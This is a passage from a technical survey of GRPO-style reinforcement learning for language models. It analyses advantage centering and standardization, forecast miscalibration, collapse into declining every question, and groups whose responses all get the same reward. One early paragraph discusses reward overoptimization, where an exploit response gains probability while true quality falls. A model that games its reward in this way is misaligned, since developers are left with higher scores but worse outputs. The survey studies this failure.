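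Only the correlation between reward and quality *within* each group affects training. A reward model might score answers to easy prompts high and answers to hard prompts low, but rank the answers to each prompt in the wrong order. Its scores could still correlate well with human judgments over a whole dataset because of the differences between prompts, which centering removes. A high overall correlation between reward and quality is therefore weak evidence that training will raise quality.

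The sign of the covariance can also change during a run, because it depends on the current probabilities. Suppose a poor response has reward and quality 0, a good one has reward 0.8 and quality 1, and an exploit has reward 1 and quality 0. At probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the covariance is 0.195, and training mostly replaces the poor response with the good one. Once the poor response has almost disappeared and the exploit has reached 0.10, the covariance is −0.018. From then on, quality falls while the reward keeps rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this pattern as its working indicator of overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward switches from rising to falling at most once as optimization gets stronger.

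Updates on other prompts can interfere too, since a network has no separate parameters for each response. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive how training on response *y* to prompt *x* changes the probability of any other response *y′* to any other prompt *x′*. For a small learning rate η,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\; \big(g(y \mid x) \cdot g(y' \mid x')\big)\, A(x, y)$$

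The product in the large parentheses measures how similar the two responses are to the network. If it is negative, reinforcing *y* makes *y′* less probable, even when *y′* is a correct answer to its own prompt. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on a single problem. On a separate test, its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 32.1% on three-step problems and fell from 44.4% to 41.1% on two-step problems. These differences are small, but *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off between whole domains. When a model was trained on chat and then on mathematics, or in the reverse order, the second stage typically lowered its performance in the first domain.

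However, a small enough step along the exact gradient of average performance over all training prompts can't lower that average, because the gradient already accounts for interference between the prompts. The step can still lower performance on particular prompts, prompts from an earlier stage, or prompts that were never in the training set.

Large or noisy steps remove even this guarantee. The clearest demonstrations use tiny policies. In *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a policy chose between two options with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. The expected gradient was the same as with any other baseline, but every choice had a positive advantage. Drawing the worthless option therefore made it more probable, and a few unlucky draws could lead the policy to keep choosing it. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the worthless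 option, with larger steps failing more often.

A baseline near the policy's average reward protects against this failure. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) prove that with the exact average as the baseline and exact rewards, no natural-gradient update on a sampled response lowers expected reward in the free-probability model. They conclude that the baseline's main benefit is making updates less aggressive. With noisy rewards, a good response can get a bad score, and the update can then lower expected reward. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge with independent random errors. Under that model, if the typical error is as large as a response's true distance from the group mean, the centered advantage has the wrong sign about 14% of the time in groups of eight. These errors average out over many groups, but each update changes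 which responses the policy samples next.

Finally, the decline may be in something the reward doesn't score. The covariance formula works for any property of a response, such as length or readability. If the responses that pass a code checker are also harder to read, readability falls even though the checker is perfectly accurate. Variety among responses can also decline, because a reward that scores each response separately doesn't measure it. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, fell below that of the base model after about 300 steps.

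### The least bad response in a bad group

Critics of the group mean usually have a different concern, that it can reinforce failed responses. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, consider rewards with a natural pass mark, such as a scale on which any score below zero is a failure. If every response in a group fails, those that score above the group mean still get a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues hold that a failed response should never get one, and write that the group mean "fundamentally inverts the desired learning signal". They expect groups in which every response fails to be common early in training and on hard tasks.

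Suppose four failed responses earn rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. The mean reward is −0.85, so the last two have positive advantages. The table shows one natural-gradient step with a learning rate of 1, assuming these four are the only possible responses and start out equally likely.

| Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.214 |
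| −0.9 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.236 |
| −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.261 |
| −0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.289 |

Expected reward rises from −0.850 to −0.838, even though all four responses fail. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so making the worst failures rarer makes other responses more common. A baseline at the pass mark would give all four responses negative advantages, but the last column of the table would be identical. Every logit would fall by an extra 0.85, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

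The objection has more force when a good response exists but wasn't sampled. Suppose each of the four failures has a probability of 24%, a fifth, correct response with a reward of 1 has the remaining 4%, and the group contains only the four failures. After an ordinary gradient step that sums the four terms with a learning rate of 1, the correct response has a probability of 3.98% with centered advantages and 4.68% with a baseline of zero, because lowering the probability of every sampled response raises the probability of the unsampled one.

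That lift doesn't depend on the quality of the fifth response, which would have gained just as much if it had been worse than the other four. Centering also makes up for the difference when the correct response does appear, by giving it a larger advantage. In a group with rewards of 1, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, the correct response has a centered advantage of 1.35, compared with 1 under the zero baseline. Over many groups, the two rules give the same expected direction. A high baseline changes how readily the policy moves away from whatever it has just tried, and Chung and colleagues found that this made their small policies slower but less likely to get stuck. The group mean can therefore be criticized for its effect on exploration, but it is a mistake to claim that it makes the update point the wrong way.

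Expected reward can also rise while the best response becomes less probable. Shang and colleagues study a policy with one excellent response (reward 1), one mediocre response (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). Under the ordinary gradient, a response's logit grows in proportion to both its probability and its advantage. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the excellent one, the excellent response loses probability until the mediocre one has nearly all of it. Expected reward never falls during this process, but the policy can then stay near the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. The natural gradient doesn't have this problem in the free-probability model, because the best response always gains probability there.

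Shang and colleagues found something similar when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting constraints. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint a response satisfied, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both versions tended to work.

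Generalization raises a harder problem for the reply. Suppose the response with −0.7 is a fluent guess and the other three are incoherent. Guessing is an improvement on this prompt, but the update changes shared parameters. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, it also raises the probability of similar responses to other prompts, possibly including fluent guesses on prompts that the policy used to work through properly. If those prompts are in the training set and the guesses turn up in their groups, the guesses will score below average and training will make them less likely again. Nothing corrects the guesses on prompts outside the training set. The argument that probabilities sum to one compares the reinforced failure with its alternatives on a single prompt, so it doesn't cover prompts where the alternatives were better. How often reinforced failures spread in this way is an empirical question.

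### A fault that every response shares

Suppose now that all the responses to a prompt have the same fault, for example that they all cite sources that don't exist, and that the evaluator deducts *c* for it. Each reward is then R_i = u_i − c, where u_i is what the response would have earned without the fault. Like any equal shift of a group's rewards, the deduction cancels out of the advantages, so training proceeds as if the fault cost nothing, no matter how large *c* is. This looks like the strongest case against centering, and a fixed baseline seems the obvious cure, since with a pass mark every response would visibly fall short. But if the policy never produces a response without the fault, the expected gradient under a fixed baseline *b* is

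$$\mathbb{E}[(u - c - b)\,g] = \mathbb{E}[u\,g] - (c + b)\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[u\,g]$$

The deduction has disappeared again. A gradient can reduce a fault only by shifting probability from responses that have it to responses that don't, and here every sampled response has it. The fixed baseline pushes all the sampled responses down, as in the example with the fifth response, but the probability they lose doesn't go specifically to responses without the fault. The problem comes as much from missing exploration as from centering.

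Matters are hardly better when responses without the fault exist but are very rare. If they make up a share *f* of the policy's output and are otherwise no different, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{df}{dt} = c\,f\,(1 - f)$$

When one response in a thousand is fault-free, the share of fault-free responses grows about 250 times more slowly than it would at one half. A group of eight contains at least one less than 1% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. Larger samples alone don't solve this. Shang and colleagues prove that even with exact gradients, which account for every possible response, wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect on training over any fixed period. The proof also applies to rewards that correctly favor such responses.

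The more direct remedy is to get better responses into the sample. *POPE* (2026) gives the policy guidance on hard problems that it almost never solves unaided. When unrelated easy problems were mixed in without guidance, the policy improved on those but stalled on the hard ones. Guidance reduced this interference. Cui and colleagues froze a model's parameters and had it combine pairs of its own attempts at a problem. Combining a correct attempt with an incorrect one gave a correct solution in 272 of 621 tries, and combining two incorrect attempts sometimes worked too. So even when a fault appears in every direct sample, the model may still be able to produce a better response.

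Because problems share the model's parameters, training on some can also help with others. Before training, Cui and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts on 18 of 28 problems. It was then trained for three rounds, each on a single problem, and the selection rule excluded any problem on which every current attempt failed. Afterward, the number of problems with no correct attempt had fallen to 12. Sixteen attempts can miss a low success rate, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the 18 occasionally, but progress on a few problems seems to have carried over to others whose own groups provided no training signal.

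## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean keeps the expected update pointing toward higher reward, but dividing by the group's standard deviation σ may not. The division multiplies each group's update by 1/σ, which differs from prompt to prompt. With a single prompt and very large groups, this would change the length of the step but not its direction. In practice, each update adds up the steps for many prompts that share the model's parameters, so lengthening some steps more than others can make the total update lower the average reward, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

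### What pass/fail training maximizes

Let p be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt passes the check. The expected reward on that prompt is p, and a single reward has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). In a large group σ comes close to this value, so the expected standardized update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1−p)). In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) use this derivation to show that GRPO with pass/fail rewards maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, not the average of p.

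The new objective increases from 0 to π as p goes from 0 to 1, so a higher pass rate is still better on every prompt, but it weights improvements differently. Raising a pass rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to the objective, while raising one from 1% to 11% adds 0.48. If an update raises the pass rate on one prompt from 1% to 11% and lowers it on another from 60% to 45%, the objective summed over the two prompts rises by 0.17, although their average pass rate falls from 30.5% to 28%.

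Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of objective matters much. With a single prompt, every increasing function of p has the same best policy, and the same is true with many prompts if the model is flexible enough to solve them all. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions in classification, where neither is best for every task, and they see no reason to prefer the arcsine to plain p. But this argument concerns the best policy of a model that can solve every prompt. While prompts still compete for the model's parameters, their weights help determine which ones the model improves on.

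Real groups are small, and Bay and Yearick work out what the division does to a single one. If k of G responses pass, each pass has the advantage (G−k)/(Gσ) and each failure −k/(Gσ). With ḡ again for the average gradient term of the passing or failing responses, the group's update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}\big) = \sigma\,\big(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

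The last step holds because σ² equals k(G−k)/G² for pass/fail rewards. Bay and Yearick call the result the group-standard-deviation identity. Dividing the advantages by σ leaves the whole update multiplied by σ. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ².

| Passes in a group of 8 | Multiplier, centered only (σ²) | Multiplier, standardized (σ) | Increase from dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 3.02 times |
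| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 2.31 times |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 | 2.07 times |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.00 times |

Dividing by σ increases the relative influence of nearly decided groups, but the table shows a milder effect than the one *What Broke & Why* describes. *What Broke & Why* says the division gives these groups the most influence and contested ones hardly any. In a group split seven to one, the odd one out gets an advantage of 2.65 in size, but the average size of the advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. If the difference between passing and failing responses is equally large in both groups, the evenly split group moves the model 2.3 times as much without the division and 1.5 times as much with it.

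Bay and Yearick examined this effect on 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, using Llama-3.1-8B's solve rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, extreme problems would supply 13.9% of the total gradient under centering and 24.7% under standardization. Small groups weaken this shift because their attempts at an extreme problem often all fail or all pass. In a simulation with groups of eight, extreme problems supplied 14.3% of the gradient under centering and 17.0% under standardization.

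The same simulation gave each of 6,000 artificial prompts its own parameter and trained for 150 steps. The quarter of prompts that started hardest reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with standardization and 0.88 without. Part of that gap may reflect faster training, because dividing by σ at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Since no two prompts shared a parameter, helping the hard ones did not hurt the others.

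### Dr. GRPO and batch-wide scaling

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, named the uneven weighting "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed dropping the division. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), maximizes the average pass rate itself when rewards are pass/fail.

Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length. GRPO averages over each response's tokens before averaging over responses, so each token of a 1,000-token failure receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token failure. This favors long wrong answers and short right ones. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with both methods, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at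 once, and its main result concerns length, so it is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by σ.

Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, is how reinforcement learning normally scales advantages. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, so prompts keep the relative weights that their raw rewards give them. This divisor changes between updates, but within an update it works like a learning rate.

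### Two prompts against one

The rules differ more when rewards are not limited to 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes in one of two styles, X or Y, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of style X on every prompt to x = 1/(1+e^(−θ)). The rewards, all of them correct, are 1 for X and 0 for Y on two prompts, and 0 for X and 10 for Y on a third.

With centered rewards, the expected push on θ from one prompt is x(1−x)(R_X − R_Y). In a large group, σ is √(x(1−x)) |R_X − R_Y|. Dividing by σ cancels the size of the reward difference and leaves ±√(x(1−x)), which is positive when R_X is larger and negative when R_Y is. At an even split, the push is (R_X − R_Y)/4 before the division and ±1/2 after it.

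| Prompt | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Centered push on θ | Standardized push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | −2.0 | +0.5 |

Centered updates favor Y, while standardized updates favor X. The sums keep their signs at every value of x, so each run keeps moving toward a single style. Mean raw reward, (2x + 10(1−x))/3, starts at 2.0. It rises toward 3.33 under centering but falls toward 0.67 under standardization.

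Small steps and exact gradients don't prevent this decline. Group size doesn't matter either, because when a group has only two different rewards, its advantages depend only on how many responses earned each. Standardization in effect gives each prompt equal weight, however large the gap between its rewards. A batch-wide standard deviation would divide all three centered pushes by the same number, so training would still favor Y.

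The example depends on the prompts sharing a parameter. If the model could use X on the first two prompts and Y on the third, both rules would train it to do so, and its mean reward would be 4.0. Real networks fall between these two cases.

### The case for standardizing

The example also assumes that a reward of 10 on one prompt is worth ten times a reward of 1 on another. If the third prompt were scored out of 10 and the others out of 1, a 10 and a 1 would both be full marks, and style X would be the better choice. Standardizing therefore makes sense when the sizes of rewards aren't comparable. A developer who mixes pass/fail mathematics with open-ended writing, scored by a reward model with no fixed range, doesn't have to work out how many points on one are worth a point on the other. However, dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges meaningless differences, such as those between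 nearly identical reward-model scores.

A scale for each *kind* of prompt is a compromise between one scale per group and one for the whole batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar preferences and keep a running mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the rewards in each cluster. They relate their advantage to GRPO's:

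$$\frac{R_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_c}\,A_i + \frac{\mu - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The last term makes a poor group's advantages negative on average, which seems to restore the group's absolute level. But if μ_c comes from earlier responses, it is an ordinary baseline and doesn't change the expected direction of the update. The important change is that σ_c replaces σ, so groups within a cluster keep their relative weights. In a test in which Qwen3-8B had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, the method reached 65.8% accuracy and GRPO 63.8%. Ten clusters also worked better than one, which amounts to a single global scale.

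Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a different defense in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, based on step size. A gradient is reliable only near the point where it is computed, so the more sharply the objective curves, the shorter the step has to be. A standard choice is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature. For pass/fail rewards, they prove that near the current parameters, the curvature on a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation, σ = √(p(1−p)). Dividing by σ therefore gives longer steps where the objective is flatter. Their bound on GRPO's convergence is better than the one for unstandardized training if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

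The proof assumes exact gradients and one correct answer per prompt. It also assumes that training on one prompt has no effect on any other, which rules out the conflict between styles X and Y. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different mathematics problems were nearly orthogonal for much of training, so the assumption is a fair approximation there, though the gradients overlapped more later. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, per-prompt standardization beat both no scaling and global scaling. At seven billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference.

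They also propose a variant that needs no assumption about interference. It selects each prompt with probability proportional to σ and then divides its update by σ. Prompts with longer steps come up less often, so the two effects cancel and the expected update again points toward higher average reward. This variant kept a small lead at the larger size, which suggests that much of the benefit of adaptive steps is available without changing the objective.

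### Forecasts that drift to the extremes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so an honest forecast earns the most on average. But however many parameters a model has, it can't know in advance whether the event will happen, so it must use the same parameters for both of these conflicting cases.

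All forecasts in a group face the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on which outcome it is. Suppose the event happens with probability r and the sampled forecasts lie close together around c, with standard deviation s. If the event happens, their rewards have a standard deviation of about s/c, and if it doesn't, about s/(1−c). Consider a forecast that is higher than the group's average by a small amount δ. Its expected advantage is

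$$\text{centered:}\quad \delta\left(\frac{r}{c} - \frac{1-r}{1-c}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{standardized:}\quad \frac{\delta}{s}\,(2r-1)$$

The centered version is zero when c equals r, so training stops at the true probability. The standardized version doesn't contain c, so if the event is more likely than not, higher forecasts have a positive expected advantage at every value of c, and the forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest one allowed.

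Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 categories of events. GRPO learned to give the highest available forecast for every category with a true probability above one half and the lowest for every category below it. They then used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with GRPO without the division. PPO and RLOO also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

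All the methods put almost the same share of forecasts on the right side of 50% (67% or 68%), so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the damage. The damage does show up in the raw reward. For an event with a true probability of 60%, a forecast of 99% earns −1.85 on average, compared with −0.67 for an honest forecast of 60% and −0.69 for an uninformative 50%.

Standardization can distort forecasts in ways other than overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast world events, proves that with more than two outcomes, it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. In the large-group limit, standardization leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards have the same standard deviation whichever outcome occurs. *AlphaBet* therefore keeps the centering but drops the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive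 Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) does the same. In its comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the division raised the score for faithfully expressed uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

### A penalty that cancels out

Penalties for wrong answers run into a related problem. Ordinary grading gives a guess some chance of credit and gives "I don't know" none, which encourages models to make things up. One remedy scores a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −λ and declining 0. If the model would be right with probability q, answering earns q − λ(1−q) on average. This is better than declining when q exceeds

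$$t^* = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.82 for λ = 4.5 and 0.9 for λ = 9. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model trained with policy gradients learns to follow this rule.

Suppose that seven responses in a group of eight decline and one answers, earning a reward of r. The group's mean is r/8 and its standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the advantage of the answer is

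$$A = \frac{r - r/8}{|r|\sqrt{7}/8} = \pm\sqrt{7} \approx \pm 2.65$$

The size of the reward cancels out, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, and a right answer gets +2.65. With a penalty of λ = 9 and 70% accuracy, the average raw reward for answering is 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2.0. But the expected advantage of the lone answer is 2.65 × (0.7 − 0.3) = +1.06, so training makes answering more common. With centering alone, the expected advantage would be −1.75.

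In this example, the expected update points the wrong way on a single prompt, whereas styles X and Y conflicted because different prompts shared a parameter. The standard deviation depends on whether the lone answer was right, so dividing by it scales gains and losses by different amounts, as it did with the two outcomes of a forecast.

When answers are so rare that a group almost never contains two, the expected push toward answering is proportional to (2q−1)√(G−1), so it changes sign at q = 0.5 rather than at t\*. With λ = 4.5, training therefore favors answering when the model is right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though answering loses points on average in that range. Che and colleagues point out that this produces the errors the penalty is supposed to prevent.

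The penalty matters again when the policy answers more often. In a group with one right answer, one wrong answer and six refusals, λ = 9 gives the right answer an advantage of 0.66 and the wrong one −2.63. For questions between the two thresholds, the effects balance when the policy answers about once per group. How often the model answers these questions, despite the negative expected reward, then depends mainly on the group size and not on the penalty. With λ = 1, the correct threshold is already 0.5, so standardization doesn't shift it. Che and colleagues note that two published successes with this kind of scoring both used λ = 1.

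They tested the predictions on a frozen Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained only a four-parameter "head" that decides whether to answer, based on how much more likely the model is to produce an answer token than a refusal token. The questions came from two trivia collections, with answers graded in advance. When answers averaged fewer than one per group, the push was the same for every penalty above 1 that they compared, as predicted. When answers were more common but still a minority, the push should in theory grow with the square root of the answer rate under standardization (an exponent of 0.5) and in direct proportion to it under centering (an exponent of 1). The measured exponents were 0.507 and 0.951. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 moved the boundary between the two regimes by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

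These are good matches, but they come from a very small trained component. Che and colleagues didn't train a full model with standardized advantages, so they did not directly show the shifted threshold in ordinary training.

### Collapse into refusal without the division

Their full-model experiment found a different failure. It used RLOO, which does not divide by σ. Standardization therefore cannot have caused what happened.

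The training mixture was 80% hard questions, which the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was 4.5, and the model began each response with either an answer token or a refusal token. The model should have learned to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, but it learned to decline everything. On 500 easy questions that it hadn't trained on, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when forced to answer.

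Average reward is a poor warning sign of collapse. Suppose the model gets 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right. It averages −2.36 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and 0.145 if it answers only the easy questions. Collapsing to declining everything therefore brings most of the possible improvement in reward. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the mean reward rises toward zero and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. In two of the three full-model runs, the reward rose over the first measurement window. In the third, the collapse was over before the window ended.

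Such a rise is compatible with the guarantee for centered updates, which covers only the average over prompts. Here the hard questions outweighed the easy ones. Che and colleagues confirmed this with a control run in which they set the reward advantages of the hard questions to zero and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

The KL penalty should have held the policy near its starting point, where it answered almost everything. Its failure follows from a short calculation. Let a be the probability of answering, v the logit that produces it, and v₀ the logit of the reference policy. The slopes of the expected reward and of the KL penalty are

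$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = a(1-a)\,\big(q - \lambda(1-q)\big), \qquad \frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL} = a(1-a)\,(v - v_0)$$

The reward and KL gradients both contain the factor a(1−a), which approaches zero as answering becomes rare. The KL penalty grows with distance in v, but its gradient shrinks along with the reward gradient. At the end of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the reward gradient measured on a fixed set of prompts was exactly zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

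The total penalty is also small. A policy that used to answer 99.9% of questions and now declines all of them has a KL distance of log(1000), or 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.07 points per question, far less than the 2.36 points saved by not answering. Measuring the distance in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the current one, would help, because that penalty grows without limit as a approaches zero and its pull toward the reference policy doesn't vanish.

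If every prompt had its own logit and the KL penalty was weak, each logit would settle near the correct decision. The proof of collapse requires that prompts share parameters, that the signal used for the decision is bounded, and that answering everything loses points on average. Che and colleagues chose their mixture to meet the last condition, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary training data would meet it. The collapse is also not necessarily permanent. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates and then returned to 1.0, although the mean recovered only to 0.65.

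Discarding and resampling groups in which every response declines doesn't solve the problem. These groups have zero gradient, so leaving them out increases the average update and the number of responses needed per update by the same factor. The reward's expected effect per sampled response therefore stays the same. But the KL penalty applies once per update, and the same number of responses now produces fewer updates. With groups of eight and an answer probability of 0.001, the penalty's effect per response becomes about 125 times weaker.

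### Reporting confidence instead of declining

The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes the option to decline out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

Developers apply the penalty only after training, by withholding answers with confidence below t\*. Every response now provides information about accuracy, so no single factor approaching zero can eliminate both the reward and the KL penalty.

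With the squared term alone, a model that is right 20% of the time and reports 0.2 would earn 0.84 on average, less than the 1 earned by a model that is always wrong and reports 0. The bonus α for correct answers removes this incentive to fail if α is greater than 1, and Che and colleagues set it to 2. They also recommend leaving out the division by σ, though they expect its distortion to be small here. Each response in a group contains its own answer, which may be right or wrong, whereas all the forecasts in each of Bereket and Leskovec's groups were scored against the same outcome.

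In a simulation with λ = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions and earned 0.199 points per question. A policy trained with the option to decline ended up answering no questions, while one trained on confidence reports answered 44.2% and earned 0.194 points per question. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of answers passing and 94% accuracy. For both models, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. No one has yet tested whether the method works as well when the model states its confidence in words.

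## Groups in which every response gets the same reward

Suppose a policy solves one problem in all eight attempts and fails another in all eight. GRPO gives all sixteen responses an advantage of zero, so neither the perfect group nor the failed one affects the model. Such groups are common with pass/fail rewards, and they are the most extreme case of centering removing information about how well the policy did.

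### No gradient at either end

When all the rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero and the advantage formula divides by zero. Training programs either set the advantages of such a zero-variance group to zero or add a tiny constant to σ, which also makes them zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that both terms in GRPO's clipped minimum are then zero for any parameters, so the reward contributes no gradient, however high or low it was. Only the KL penalty still contributes a gradient for the group.

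*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested such groups on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. If training has taught the policy to solve a problem every time, only the KL penalty still acts on that problem, and it moves the policy toward an earlier model that may have solved it less often.

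When every response in a group gets the same reward, the policy's pass rate on the prompt is probably very high or very low, but the rewards give no basis for preferring one response over another.

### How often it happens

If each response passes independently with probability p, a group of G is all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1−p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is the sum:

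$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 25% or 75% | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight have zero variance when the pass rate is below 8.3%. For groups of 64, the same formula gives a threshold of 1.1%.

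A policy's average accuracy understates the problem. Suppose it solves half of its prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. The average is 50%, and if every prompt had that pass rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have zero variance. The actual share is 66%. The formula gives high values at both ends and low ones in the middle, so spreading the prompts out around a given average can only raise the share. (Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.)

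In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often every response in a group got the same reward while they trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four. Of the 800 groups they logged in one run, 69.25% had zero variance, with 54.75% all wrong and 14.5% all right. If every prompt had a pass rate of 25%, close to the untrained model's accuracy, the share would have been 32%. For groups of two, they report a share of 90%, against 56% for a uniform pass rate. The 90% is probably too high, because their figures fit a calculation that estimated each prompt's pass rate from only two attempts. If they did calculate it that way, the share they actually observed was 80%.

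The problem persists in larger groups. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found zero reward variance in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps with groups of eight on MATH. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

The share of groups with identical rewards can rise because a model is improving or because it is getting worse. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept growing as its model improved. Aphale and Liu describe the opposite case. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to imitate worked solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, then applied GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Longer preparation raised the pass rate before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was 0.481, compared with 0.806 after the shortest preparation.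 In one run from the longest-prepared model, the pass rate on 40 test problems fell from 8.5% at update 50 to 2.0% at update 200. At a pass rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight have no gradient. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with pass rates of 35% or more, didn't collapse under the same training.

Aphale and Liu explain the collapse as a cycle in which a narrow policy produces identical rewards and so loses the gradient it would need to recover. A group without a gradient doesn't change the policy, so this explains why a policy might stay bad better than why it gets worse. They suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, cause the further decline. But the pass rate had already more than halved in the first 50 updates, when many groups should still have had mixed rewards, and pass@10 partly recovered after update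 200, from 0.176 to 0.331. Lost gradients may therefore have prolonged the decline without starting it.

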